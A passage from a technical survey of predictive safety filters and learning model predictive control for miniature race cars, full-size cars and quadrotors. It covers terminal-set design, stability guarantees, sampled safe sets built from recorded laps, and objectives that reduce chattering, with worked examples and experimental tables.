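where $M \preceq N$ means that $x^\top M x \le x^\top N x$ for every $x$. The Lyapunov function $\bar x^\top P\bar x$ must therefore decrease at each step by at least $\bar x^\top Q\bar x + \bar u^\top R\bar u$. For the linear approximation, it would be enough if the function never increased. The designer demands a larger decrease, through the choice of $Q$ and $R$, as a reserve against the error in that approximation.

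The unknowns $P$ and $K$ multiply each other in this condition, which makes it nonconvex. A standard substitution removes the difficulty. With $E = P^{-1}$ and $Y = KE$, the condition becomes

$$
\begin{bmatrix}
E & (A_iE+B_iY)^\top & EQ^{1/2} & Y^\top R^{1/2}\\
A_iE+B_iY & E & 0 & 0\\
Q^{1/2}E & 0 & I & 0\\
R^{1/2}Y & 0 & 0 & I
\end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 ,
$$

where every entry is linear in $E$ and $Y$. An optimization problem with conditions of this kind is a *semidefinite program*, which is convex.

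The ellipsoid must also respect the limits. For a state limit $a^\top x \le b$ and a steady state $x_i$, this requires

$$
a^\top E\,a \le \big(b - a^\top x_i\big)^2 .
$$

The left side measures how far the ellipsoid extends towards the limit, and the right side measures how much room the steady state leaves. The input limits give a similar condition, with $Y$ describing how much input the feedback law uses. (The printed version of this condition has $E$ in place of $Y$.) The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to $\sqrt{\det E}$, so the program maximizes the volume by minimizing $-\log\det E$. The logarithm keeps the objective convex.

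Using one set for all bends makes it smaller than necessary on the straights, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose that $\bar x^+ = 1.5\,\bar x + \bar u$, that the input can range from −0.5 to 0.5, and that $K = -0.6$. The deviation then shrinks by 10% per step, and the feedback stays within the input limits for deviations of up to 0.83. If the sharpest bend needs an input of 0.2 to follow the centre line, only 0.3 remains for corrections in that direction, and the set shrinks to ±0.5, which then also applies on the straights. A gain of −0.51 would allow ±0.59, but the deviation would shrink by only 1% per step, leaving almost no reserve for errors in the linear model.

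### Searching for a state that leaves the set

The semidefinite program covers only linear models at 21 curvatures. To check the ellipsoid for the nonlinear car at every curvature in between, Tearle and colleagues solve a second problem:

$$
\max_{\bar x,\,c} \;\; (\bar x^{+})^\top P\,\bar x^{+}
\quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar x^\top P\bar x \le 1, \quad -2.5 \le c \le 2.5,
$$

where $\bar x^+$ comes from the nonlinear model with the feedback law $K$. The problem looks for the state in the ellipsoid that ends up furthest out after one step. If the maximum is below 1, no state leaves and the set is invariant. Otherwise the designer shrinks the ellipsoid and tries again, in the worst case until only the steady state remains.

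Tearle and colleagues ran this search from 1,000 random starting points, and the result never exceeded 1. This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the value is at most 1 at every state, because the problem is nonconvex and each search may stop at a local maximum. If the starting points are independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of them lead to a value above 1, but there could still be a small region of states where the value exceeds 1.

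The invariance also holds only while the curvature stays constant. The track consists of segments of constant curvature, and the steady state jumps where a straight meets a bend. At 1 m/s, the required yaw rate goes from 0 to 2.5 rad/s at the entrance to the tightest bend, so a state inside the old ellipsoid can be outside the new one. Tearle and colleagues found that the feedback law handled these jumps in practice and left them out of the design. The filter also has to estimate which bend the plan will end in. It uses the curvature at a point ahead of the car, whose distance depends on the horizon and the requested drive command.

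### A careless driver and an untrained network

The filter ran at 80 Hz with a horizon of 60 steps, so it planned 0.75 s ahead. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car, and a laptop solved the planning problem with a fast approximate solver and sent the commands by radio. The front corners of the car's outline had to stay within the track. The objective also contained a small penalty on rapid changes of input, which reduces oscillation near the limits but may make the filter slightly alter even a safe command.

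In the first experiment, a person drove a lap with a joystick. While the person drove normally, the applied commands stayed close to the requested ones. Then the driver deliberately failed to steer round corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter changed both steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

The second experiment used imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to copy an expert, here a predictive racing controller that maximizes progress along the track. A network trained only on the expert's laps has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The DAgger algorithm (short for "dataset aggregation") therefore lets the network drive, uses the expert to compute the best command in every state the car reached, adds these examples to the training data and retrains the network. The expert can compute these commands offline, so it can plan further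 ahead than it could in real time.

DAgger requires a poorly trained network to drive the physical car, so the filter protected the car throughout training. The network received the five track-relative state variables and 30 curvature values for the next 1.5 m of track. In the first episode, the network repeatedly steered to cut corners, and the filter made many large corrections. By about the fifth episode, the car followed a line close to the expert's with almost no large corrections.

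In both experiments, Tearle and colleagues departed from the theory by using soft constraints for the track limits and the terminal condition, so that the optimization always has a solution. The planned path may then leave the track, so the proof of recursive feasibility does not guarantee safety. The evidence for safety is therefore experimental. The published plots cover one lap with the human driver and two training episodes, without a count of violations or a comparison run without the filter.

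### Stability as well as safety

A car can stay on the road and still weave from one edge of the lane to the other. In *Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances*, Didier, Zanelli and colleagues (2024) give the example of oscillations caused by a human's delayed reactions. They add that safety filters can themselves cause oscillations or hold a system at an unintended equilibrium. Several groups have therefore extended the predictive filter so that it also makes the system converge to a target, such as the centre of a lane.

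Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, do this with a cost like the one that ordinary MPC minimizes,

$$
J = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) + V_f(x_N),
$$

where $\ell$ grows with the distance from the target and $V_f$ accounts for the time after the horizon. The filter still minimizes the change to the driver's command, but it accepts only plans whose cost is at most a bound $J_B$. If the plan chosen at step $k$ has the cost $V(k)$, a simple choice for the next bound is

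$$
J_B(k+1) = V(k) - \zeta\,\ell(x(k),u(k)), \qquad 0 < \zeta \le 1 .
$$

A plan that meets this bound always exists because, with a suitable terminal cost, the shifted plan from the proof of recursive feasibility has a cost of at most $V(k) - \ell(x(k),u(k))$. The cost therefore decreases whenever the system is away from the target, and because it can't become negative, the system must converge.

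This rule guarantees what Milios and colleagues call bounded convergence: a system that starts near the target stays near it and eventually reaches it, though it may take detours. Suppose the cost is the sum of the squared distances from the lane centre, $\zeta$ is 1, and the car can move sideways by up to 1 m per step. A car 1 m from the centre has a bound of 2, so it can choose a plan through the distances 1, 0, 1 and 0, which has a cost of 2. When the car reaches the centre, the bound is 1, so it can swerve out once more and return. After that the bound is 0, and the car has to stay in the centre.

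Uniform asymptotic stability rules out this detour because it requires the bound to depend on the car's current distance from the target, so a car that reaches the centre must stay there. Milios and colleagues suggest this stronger guarantee for driver assistance and the weaker one for collecting data, when a system should explore and then return for another run.

A simulation tested bounded convergence on a car making two lane changes, with a horizon of 0.6 s and $\zeta$ free to vary between 0.1 and 1. For the first five seconds, the filter passed the simulated driver's commands, including some very harsh steering. It then corrected commands that would have made the car unstable. The smallest permitted $\zeta$, here 0.1, limits the total cost of the actual drive to ten times the cost of the first plan.

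Didier and colleagues also cover bounded disturbances. Their filter stores a fallback plan and requires the cost of the new plan, shifted by one step, to be at least $(1-\rho)\,\ell$ lower than the fallback's. For $0 \le \rho < 1$, the system stays within its limits and converges to a region around the target whose size depends on the disturbances. Very large values of $\rho$ turn the method back into an ordinary safety filter. The proof requires a valid plan at each step, not the best one, which is useful when the solver has little time.

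The simulation used the miniature car from the racing experiment on a straight road, with its tyre forces reduced to 30% to imitate a slippery surface. The car had to stay within 0.1 m of the centre. The proposed commands could violate this limit. The ordinary filter prevented violations but did not guarantee convergence. With $\rho = 0$ the car returned to the centre, and with $\rho = 0.99$ it returned more slowly but with fewer interventions. The design treats the difference between the linear and nonlinear models as a disturbance, but the disturbance set covers it only approximately.

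The filter by Yan and colleagues solves two problems at each step. The first is an ordinary MPC problem, whose solution serves as a reference plan (the "copilot" of the title). The second finds the input closest to the driver's command for which a new plan can reach the same state as the reference plan after $M$ steps, with a cost over those steps that exceeds the reference plan's by at most $a\,\ell(x,u)$, where $u$ is the input applied now.

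The reason this gives stability is short. Let $V^*(x)$ be the cost of the reference plan. Following the new plan for $M$ steps and the reference plan after that costs at most $V^*(x) + a\,\ell(x,u)$. Once the system has taken the first step, the cost $\ell(x,u)$ of that step drops out, and extending the plan at the end adds nothing to the total. So

$$
V^*(x^+) \le V^*(x) - (1-a)\,\ell(x,u),
$$

and for $a$ below 1 the system converges. With $a$ at 1 or above, the proof guarantees only safety. The designer can therefore start with a large $a$ to let a learning agent explore, and lower it later to bring the system back. In one simulation, a wheeled robot received commands to drive to a corner of its permitted area and stay there. When $a$ dropped from 100 to 0.5, it returned to its starting point even though the commands continued to point to the corner.

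Milios et al. and Didier et al. both prove recursive feasibility for their filters under stated assumptions, although Yan et al. object that adding a stability condition to an existing filter may destroy this property. The two-layer design requires its plans to rejoin the reference plan at one particular state, whereas an ordinary filter accepts any plan that ends in the terminal set. It also has to solve two optimization problems per step, and its proof does not cover disturbances.

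All three methods make the filter more dependent on the task. An ordinary safety filter needs only the location of the road, while a stability filter also needs a target. If the driver wants to take an exit while the target is still the centre of the lane, the filter will eventually steer the car back. All three papers test their methods only in simulation.

### Full-size cars

Researchers have tested related filters on full-size cars, but these filters look up a learned safety function instead of solving a planning problem while the car is driving. Dallas and colleagues built one that slowed a racing driver before each bend. For one bend where the driver steered too little, they simulated how the car would have responded to the driver's unfiltered commands, and the simulated car left the track.

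In a harder test, described in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) told a professional driver to force an electric passenger car out of a marked corridor on a closed skidpad with their filter running. The car reached 20.8 m/s and about 1 g of acceleration, and its centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session. The filter changed 84% of the driver's commands while the car was moving. Near the edge of the safe set, it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver.

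Their learned function takes the shape of the next 254 m of track as an input, so it doesn't assume constant curvature. A version trained only on other circuits also kept the car in the corridor. An automated racing controller lapped an oval in 18.1 s with this version and in 18.4 s with a version whose training included the oval.

Another input is the friction coefficient, which measures the tyres' grip. Simulations with 30 runs for each combination show that setting it too high or too low is dangerous.

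| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs in which the car left the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

If the assumed friction is too high, the filter intervenes too little. If the assumed friction is too low, the filter intervenes more often, but its corrections don't suit a car with more grip and can push the car out of the corridor. On the real car, Sahin and colleagues tried assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface with a friction of 0.92, and the car stayed inside the corridor. They didn't test larger errors or a wet surface. The learned function has no formal guarantee, and it accounts for only the car's centre of gravity, not its whole outline.

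Testing whether a filter helps ordinary drivers requires a control group, because people improve with practice and may drive differently if they believe a computer is assisting them. *Safety with Agency* (2025) accounts for both effects in a study of 83 participants. The study compared unassisted driving with two filters based on the same learned safety function, one of which was designed to intervene smoothly. The researchers told all participants, including those who received no assistance, that they might receive it. They recorded how safely the participants drove and how much control and comfort they felt.

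## A race car that builds its terminal set from past laps

To design a terminal set for their miniature car, Tearle and colleagues needed a tyre model, a semidefinite program and a numerical search for states that leave the set. A car that drives the same track repeatedly can instead build a terminal set from its own recordings. Every state on a completed lap is safe, because the rest of the recording shows how to continue from there. *Learning model predictive control* (LMPC), which Rosolia and Borrelli (2016) introduced in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, uses this fact for racing. The controller plans a short distance ahead, requires each plan to end in a recorded state, and adds every completed lap to the record.

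LMPC is a complete controller, not a safety filter. It chooses every input itself to minimize a cost such as lap time. But its terminal set doesn't depend on that cost, so a filter can use the same set to supervise any other controller.

### The sampled safe set and the learned terminal cost

Let $x_t^i$ and $u_t^i$ be the state and input at step $t$ of lap $i$. The *sampled safe set* after lap $j$ contains every state of every successful lap so far:

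$$
\mathcal{SS}^j = \bigcup_{i \in M^j} \; \bigcup_{t \ge 0} \{x_t^i\},
$$

where $M^j$ lists the laps up to $j$ that reached the target. The theory assumes that the target is an equilibrium, where the car can stay forever. Each state in the set therefore has a recorded input that leads to another state in the set, so the set is control invariant even though it consists of separate points.

The recordings also show how much it costs to finish from each state. Let $h(x,u)$ be the cost of one step, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. For lap time, $h$ is 1 until the car arrives. The learned terminal cost is the lowest recorded cost from $x$ to the target,

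$$
Q^j(x) = \min_{(i,t)\,:\,x_t^i = x} \; \sum_{k \ge t} h(x_k^i,u_k^i),
$$

taken over the successful laps, and it is infinite for any state not in the record. At each step of lap $j$, the controller solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \quad & \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} h(x_i,u_i) + Q^{j-1}(x_N) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_0 = x(k), \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \\
& x_i \in \mathbb{X}, \quad u_i \in \mathbb{U}, \quad i = 0,\dots,N-1, \\
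& x_N \in \mathcal{SS}^{j-1},
\end{aligned}
$$

and applies $u_0$.

### Why a plan always exists and the cost never rises

Both proofs assume an exact model, no disturbances, the same starting state for every lap, and one successful lap to begin with.

At the start of lap $j$, the first $N$ steps of the previous lap are a valid plan, because they begin at the same state and end in a recorded one. After that, the usual proof of recursive feasibility applies. Each plan ends in a recorded state, and the input that the car applied there can be used as the missing last step, which leads to another recorded state.

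For the cost, let $J^j$ be the total cost of lap $j$ and $V_t$ the cost of the best plan at step $t$ of that lap, including the terminal cost. Repeating the previous lap is one of the plans available at the start, so $V_0 \le J^{j-1}$. Shifting a plan by one step removes the cost of the step just taken and adds nothing, because the appended step was already part of $Q^{j-1}$. Therefore

$$
V_{t+1} \le V_t - h(x_t^j,u_t^j).
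$$

Adding up these inequalities over the whole lap shows that its total cost is at most $V_0$, and so

$$
J^j \le V_0 \le J^{j-1}.
$$

The proof shows that no lap is worse than the one before it, though the laps may not improve. Rosolia and Borrelli show that if the laps stop changing, the final lap is optimal for strictly convex problems under some further conditions. In other problems it may be only locally optimal, for example because the car keeps passing an obstacle on the slower side.

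In the simulations, most of the improvement came early. With a horizon of four steps, a simple car model that had to drive round an obstacle needed 39 steps in the initial run, then 21, 18, 17 and finally 16.

### An example with two recordings

A car must travel in a straight line from rest at 0 m to rest at 9 m without passing the 9 m mark. In each one-second step, its position increases by its current speed and its speed changes by the input, which lies between −1 and 1. The table gives the car's position and speed in two recorded runs and in the run that LMPC produces from them with horizon $N=2$.

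| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 5, 1 | 6, 1 | 7, 1 | 8, 1 | 9, 0 |
| Run B | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 2 | 8, 1 | 9, 0 |
| New run | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | 6, 2 | 8, 1 | 9, 0 | | |

Run A starts fast and finishes slowly, while run B does the opposite. Both take 8 s. In the new run, after two steps the car is at 1 m, moving at 2 m/s. From there it can reach three recorded states in two more steps. The state at 4 m and 2 m/s has three recorded steps left, the one at 5 m and 1 m/s has four, and the one at 6 m and 2 m/s has two. The controller chooses the last. To get there the car accelerates to 3 m/s, faster than in either recording, and then joins run B, in which the car braked in time from that state.

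The new run takes 6 s, the shortest possible time. A two-step plan from the start is too short to reach the 9 m mark, but the terminal cost accounts for the rest of the run.

### When the controller may average recorded states

Requiring a plan to end exactly at one of the recorded states leads to a mixed-integer problem, which is slow to solve. Letting the plan end anywhere in the convex hull of those states makes the problem much easier. With linear dynamics and convex constraints, this is safe for the same reason that the 2018 scheme could add averages of planned states to its terminal set. If the controller averages the recorded inputs with the same weights as the states, the system moves to the same average of the next recorded states, which is also in the hull. The controller averages the recorded costs in the same way. The proof about the cost also requires the step cost to be convex.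 A cost that counts steps isn't convex, because a state halfway to the target still costs a full step.

Averaging can fail if the constraints aren't convex. When one lap passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average runs into it. Averaging can also fail when the dynamics are nonlinear. If two cars start at the same place with the same speed, one heading 90° to the left and the other 90° to the right, their average next position is where they started, but a car with the average heading drives straight ahead. With headings of 5° to either side, the two positions differ by only 0.4% of the distance travelled. A race car can therefore average recorded states that are close together, but this is an approximation without a guarantee.

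### The Berkeley race car

Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli (2016) first applied LMPC to racing in *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control*, testing it on a single corner in a detailed vehicle simulator. They approximated the last two trajectories by fifth-degree polynomials and let the plan end anywhere between them.

Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car*, raced the Berkeley Autonomous Race Car, a real one-tenth-scale car, on an oval and an L-shaped track. The controller ran on a laptop at 10 Hz with a horizon of 12 steps, or 1.2 s. Its terminal set was the convex hull of 40 recorded states, 20 from each of the last two laps. At every step, the controller chose these states near the point where the previous plan would end if extended by one step. Solving the optimization took less than 10 ms on average, compared with 90 ms for the polynomial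 version.

A racing car doesn't stop at the finish line, so the target isn't an equilibrium. The controller therefore stored two consecutive laps at a time, which extended the recorded states past the line.

The controller also learned its prediction model from the laps. Position and heading follow from the velocities by geometry and need no learning. The forward speed $v_x$, sideways speed $v_y$ and yaw rate $r$ depend on the tyres, so the controller fitted a linear formula for each one. The formula for the forward speed is

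$$
v_x^+ \approx \gamma_1 v_x + \gamma_2 v_y + \gamma_3 r + \gamma_4 a + \gamma_5 ,
$$

where $a$ is the acceleration command. The other two use the steering angle instead. The fit uses the 80 most similar recorded states and gives closer ones more weight. The controller repeats it for every point along the plan, so the model can change as the tyres approach their limit.

The car began with two laps that followed a fixed path at 1.2 m/s. Lap times then fell until they settled after 29 laps. By then the car braked before corners, cut them and accelerated out of them, although it had not been given a racing line. Its sideways acceleration came close to 1 g, about the limit of its tyres.

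The local regression needs enough nearby data, which a car that keeps going faster may not have. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing*, therefore start with a physical model and fit only its error. When there is no similar data, a penalty on large coefficients shrinks this correction to zero and leaves the physical model, whereas the same penalty in the 2019 method would shrink the whole model to zero. They ran the controller on a full-size car from the Indy Autonomous Challenge, and the car's line through a hairpin improved over 20 laps. They acknowledge that local convex terminal sets make computation faster but give up the guarantee of feasibility.

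### Learning to drift

In *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026), Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues extend LMPC to driving beyond the tyres' normal grip. They simulated a small car on a slippery 80 m circuit. The terminal set is the convex hull of 32 recorded states, 16 neighbouring samples from each of the two latest accepted laps. The terminal constraint is soft, so a plan may end outside the hull at a penalty.

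The controller also limits the yaw rate and the sideslip, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. The sideslip limit starts at 7° and can rise to 38°. Each accepted lap widens both limits by a fifth of their range, and each rejected lap narrows them by a tenth. A lap is accepted only if the car overshoots the edge of the track by at most 2 cm and the solver fails in at most 15% of the steps. If the solver fails, a simple path-following controller takes over.

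The controller's objective rewards progress along the track and not drifting, but the car began to drift on lap 11. At one corner, its speed rose from 1.65 m/s on lap 3 to 2.83 m/s on lap 12, when the sideslip was 16°. By lap 30, the sideslip there had reached 31°. Because the terminal set is built from past laps, it came to include states far from ordinary cornering that nobody had designed a set for.

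Wider limits alone did not produce the drift. When Zhao and colleagues stopped adding laps to the terminal set after lap 8, the car had not drifted by lap 12. A version with a regression model adapted from the 2019 experiments didn't drift either, and on its worst lap it overshot the track edge by 21 mm. That comparison favours the physical model because the simulated car obeyed that model's tyre equations. When the simulated car followed a different tyre law, it began to drift one lap later.

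In one test, the vehicle model ran on a separate real-time computer, and 62 of 6,315 commands arrived too late. When this happened, the simulated car kept applying the previous command. None of the tests used a real car. Because of the soft constraint and the 2 cm tolerance, the case for the car's safety depends on simulation results rather than the feasibility proof.

### From racing controller to safety filter

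The feasibility proof doesn't use the cost function, so a designer can turn LMPC into a predictive safety filter by removing $h$ and $Q$ and minimizing the change to the proposed input. The sampled safe set serves as the filter's terminal set, and the recorded inputs serve as the backup law inside it. Each recording must end in a safe state, such as with the car at rest on the track. Any driver can record the laps. If a learning agent completes a lap under the filter and the car then stops safely, that lap can also enlarge the set.

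Suppose the filter uses the two recordings above, the car is at 1 m with a speed of 2 m/s, and the proposed input is 0.4. With $N=2$, only inputs of −1, 0 and 1 lead to a recorded state, so the filter returns 0. With $N=3$, it can pass 0.4 unchanged, because inputs of −0.8 and −0.6 then take the car to the recorded state at 7 m and 1 m/s. If the terminal set is the convex hull of the recorded states, the filter can pass 0.4 even with $N=2$, because a second input of −0.4 takes the car to 5.4 m and 2 m/s, between two states of run B. The hull is valid here because the dynamics are linear.

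If all the recorded laps are slow, the filter restricts a fast driver, because the car must always be able to slow down and join a recorded lap within the horizon. The cart similarly had to be able to stop.

UPSi, the filter with an ensemble of neural networks, enlarges its terminal set in a similar way. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, it removes outliers from the starting states of its reliable plans and encloses the rest in a convex hull or an ellipsoid. In *Differentiable Predictive Control for Robotics* (2024), the filter for a simulated quadcopter builds its terminal set from the simulated flights used to train the controller. It discards flights that violate a constraint and assumes that points between safe points are also safe, an assumption that only an unlimited number of flights could guarantee.

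### The first lap, the same track and disturbances

LMPC needs a safe trajectory to start. Rosolia and Borrelli don't consider this a serious restriction for race cars, since a car can follow the track very slowly. A person can also drive the initial laps. The requirement is harder to meet for tasks that can't be done slowly, such as landing a rocket.

The method also needs a repeated task. The proof about the cost requires the same starting state each time, but a filter can start from any state that has a plan. The track and its obstacles still have to stay the same. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that a terminal set computed for one environment may be invalid in another. If somebody leaves a box on the track, every recorded state whose recorded path leads into the box becomes unsafe unless the car can avoid it another way.

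Disturbances are the most serious objection. A recorded lap shows what happened under one sequence of gusts. If the car returns to a recorded state and repeats the recorded input, a different gust can push it into an unrecorded, unsafe state.

Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019) solve this for linear systems with bounded disturbances in *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*. At each step of a run, their controller plans a feedback policy that reaches the old safe set under every possible disturbance. They then store all the states that the system could have reached under that policy, as well as those it did reach. If $\mathcal{R}_{t\to t+k}$ is the set of states reachable $k$ steps after step $t$, the new safe set is

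$$
\mathcal{CS}^j = \operatorname{Conv}\left( \bigcup_{t}\bigcup_{k=0}^{N} \mathcal{R}_{t\to t+k} \;\cup\; \mathcal{CS}^{j-1} \right),
$$

where Conv denotes the convex hull. This set is invariant under all the disturbances. The first set can be a very small region around the target. The designer can then start new runs near the edge of the region where the controller works, which makes the region grow.

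The simple shifting proof no longer works, because the type of feedback used in the plan may be unable to keep the system in the new set. The controller therefore lets each plan switch from optimized feedback to averages of stored inputs. It solves a separate problem for each of the $N+1$ possible switching times and uses the best result. The method may also have to store about 350,000 points for every step of a run if the disturbance set has four corners and the horizon is 10.

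For nonlinear systems with noise, the evidence is mostly experimental. *SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026) simulates many random input sequences in parallel on a graphics processor and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower costs. Leaving the track or ending outside the safe set adds a penalty. A fixed high penalty made the car slow and a fixed low one made it unsafe, so the controller tries several penalty weights at once and picks the lowest-cost plan that satisfies the constraints.

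In a noisy racing simulation, the original LMPC never completed more than five laps without crashing, while the new controller completed 150. Zang and colleagues also tested the new controller on a real one-fifth-scale off-road car driving on grass, with an imperfect model and satellite positioning. The initial lap took 52.13 s at a reference speed of 2 m/s, and the average speed rose by 75% to 3.5 m/s over the following laps. An earlier LMPC method for noisy systems crashed on the same track. The original guarantee doesn't carry over to these results, because the controller penalizes violations rather than forbidding them.

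*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) does offer a guarantee for nonlinear systems. Its method needs recorded trajectories and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the dynamics can change between states. From these it computes a set that lies inside the true safe set, without averaging distant states. But the computation is a form of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, so it becomes intractable with many state variables, and the method's simple switching filter may chatter.

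## Small quadrotors: oscillation at the limits and optimization on board

Most of the filters so far aim to change the current command as little as possible. This objective can make a small quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) oscillate near a limit. Quadrotors also leave little time for computation, because they are unstable and may need hundreds of commands per second from a tiny processor.

### Why correcting only the next input causes chattering

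Suppose a controller keeps steering a drone towards a wall. The filter passes its commands as long as the drone can still stop in time. When the filter finally intervenes, so little room is left that the correction has to be large. This pushes the drone back from the wall and the cycle repeats, the same chattering that occurs with the pendulum's switching filter.

The cart in front of the wall shows how the large corrections arise. At 7 m and 2 m/s, with a horizon of $N=4$, the filter applied +1.33 m/s² when the controller proposed full acceleration. If the controller proposes full acceleration again half a second later, the filter must apply about −1.9 m/s², which is almost full braking. A filter that minimized the sum of the squared corrections over two steps would first apply 0 and then −1.2 m/s².

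Chattering can also undermine the filter's guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that engineers may not have covered such rapid input changes when they identified the model, so the model error can exceed its assumed bound. In their simulations, the ordinary filter chattered even with a very accurate model, so improving the model is not enough to prevent chattering.

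### Penalizing input changes or counting later corrections

For their miniature race car, Tearle and colleagues added a penalty on changes of input to the filter's objective. In general form, the penalty is

$$
\sum_{j=0}^{M_r-1} w_j\,\lVert u_j - u_{j-1}\rVert^2 ,
$$

where $u_{-1}$ is the input applied at the previous time step, $M_r$ is the number of steps covered and $w_j$ are weights. The penalty applies everywhere, so it can alter safe commands as well. A hard limit on the change per step needs careful tuning, because a tight limit restricts the controller and a loose one has no effect.

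Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead count the corrections that the filter will probably have to make later. At each time step, they simulate the controller on the nominal model for $M$ steps, starting from the current state:

$$
\bar u_j = \pi(\bar x_j), \qquad \bar x_{j+1} = f(\bar x_j,\bar u_j), \qquad \bar x_0 = x(k),
$$

where $\pi$ is the controller. The filter then minimizes

$$
\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j\,\lVert \bar u_j - u_j \rVert^2
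$$

under the usual constraints. With $M=1$ this is the ordinary filter. Recursive feasibility carries over because its proof uses only the constraints.

The method needs a controller that the computer can query in simulated states, such as a neural network, so it can't be used with a human pilot. The simulation also leaves out the filter's corrections, so its predictions become less accurate once the filter intervenes. A designer can allow for this by giving later steps less weight, and the experiments used $w_j = 0.85^j$.

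If every plan has to end at a standstill, the new objective also counts the braking in the backup plan, which the system usually never carries out. With $N=4$ and $M=2$, the cart's filter would return 0 instead of full acceleration even on an empty track. Lengthening the horizon to $N=6$ removes the effect, because the cart can then accelerate for two steps and stop in the remaining four. The horizon should therefore be somewhat longer than $M$, or the terminal set should contain moving states.

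### Flying a Crazyflie near its limits

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the objectives on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadrotor. The drone's task was to move back and forth along a line, 1.5 m to either side of the centre, once every 10 s. The filter had to keep its position within 0.75 m of the centre and its speed within 0.5 m/s. The requested motion breaks both limits, with a peak speed of about 0.94 m/s. The filter planned 10 steps ahead at 25 Hz and corrected a position target, which the drone's built-in controller followed. They flew the drone five times with each setting.

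Near the limits, the drone oscillated by an average of 16.3 cm with the one-step filter and 3.6 cm with $M=10$. The table gives averages over the five flights. The first two numeric columns are root sums of squares over a whole flight, and the last is the number of corrections of at least 10% of the applied input.

| Objective | Rate of change of input (m/s) | Total correction (m) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
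|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| One step | 30.3 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One step, penalty on changes | 15.9 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |
| $M=2$ | 23.2 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| $M=5$ | 13.7 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| $M=10$ | 6.2 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |

The filter with $M=10$ corrected more than twice as many commands as the one-step filter, but its corrections were smaller and came earlier. Penalizing changes led to the most interventions, and the commands were still much rougher than with $M=10$.

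Simulations of a cart balancing a pole gave similar results with a linear regulator and two reinforcement learning controllers. The multi-step objective reduced the input's rate of change by up to 73% compared with the one-step filter. When the controller followed a fast but safe path, only the filter with the penalty interfered. Solving the optimization took about 7%, 22% and 60% longer with $M=2$, 5 and 10, and 45% longer with the penalty.

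### Policies with several good actions

These objectives all assume that the controller proposes one command at a time. A learned policy may instead propose several, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The average of the two would hit the obstacle, and filtering only the likelier one can leave the vehicle stuck if that side is blocked. The parking filter by Jun and Joa therefore treats the proposals as a probability distribution over whole trajectories,

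$$
P(x) = \sum_{m} \alpha_m\, \mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu_m,\Sigma_m),
$$

where $\mu_m$ is the trajectory of option $m$, $\alpha_m$ is its weight and $\Sigma_m$ determines how quickly the probability density falls away from it.

The filter minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

$$
D(Q\,\Vert\,P) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log Q(x) - \log P(x)\big].
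$$

Here $Q$ is a very narrow normal distribution around the filter's own trajectory $\hat x$. Its width is fixed, so the first term is the same for every trajectory. As the width goes to zero, minimizing the divergence becomes minimizing $-\log P(\hat x)$, which means finding the permitted trajectory with the highest density. This takes one optimization, however many options there are.

Suppose the policy proposes moving 1 m to the right with weight 0.6 or 1 m to the left with weight 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and a wall blocks everything to the right of the centre. A filter that considers only the likelier option goes straight ahead, which is as close as it can get to that option. The mixture's density 1 m to the left is about 100 times its density at the centre, so going left is the best solution. But the density at first falls to the left of the centre, so a solver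 that starts there may not find this solution. Jun and Joa note that their solver guarantees only a local optimum.

Each of the 100 parking simulations had four options, and in half of the simulations a wall blocked the options that the policy initially favoured. With a horizon of 2 s, the new filter parked the car in all 50 blocked cases and 49 of the 50 open ones. Filtering only the most likely option succeeded in none of the blocked cases and all of the open ones. Filtering every option separately and executing the best result succeeded in none of the blocked cases and 17 of the open ones. In the failed runs, the car didn't reach a parking space within 50 s.

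Jun and Joa also bound how much the filter can reduce the policy's expected return $J$:

$$
J(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,A}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\delta}.
$$

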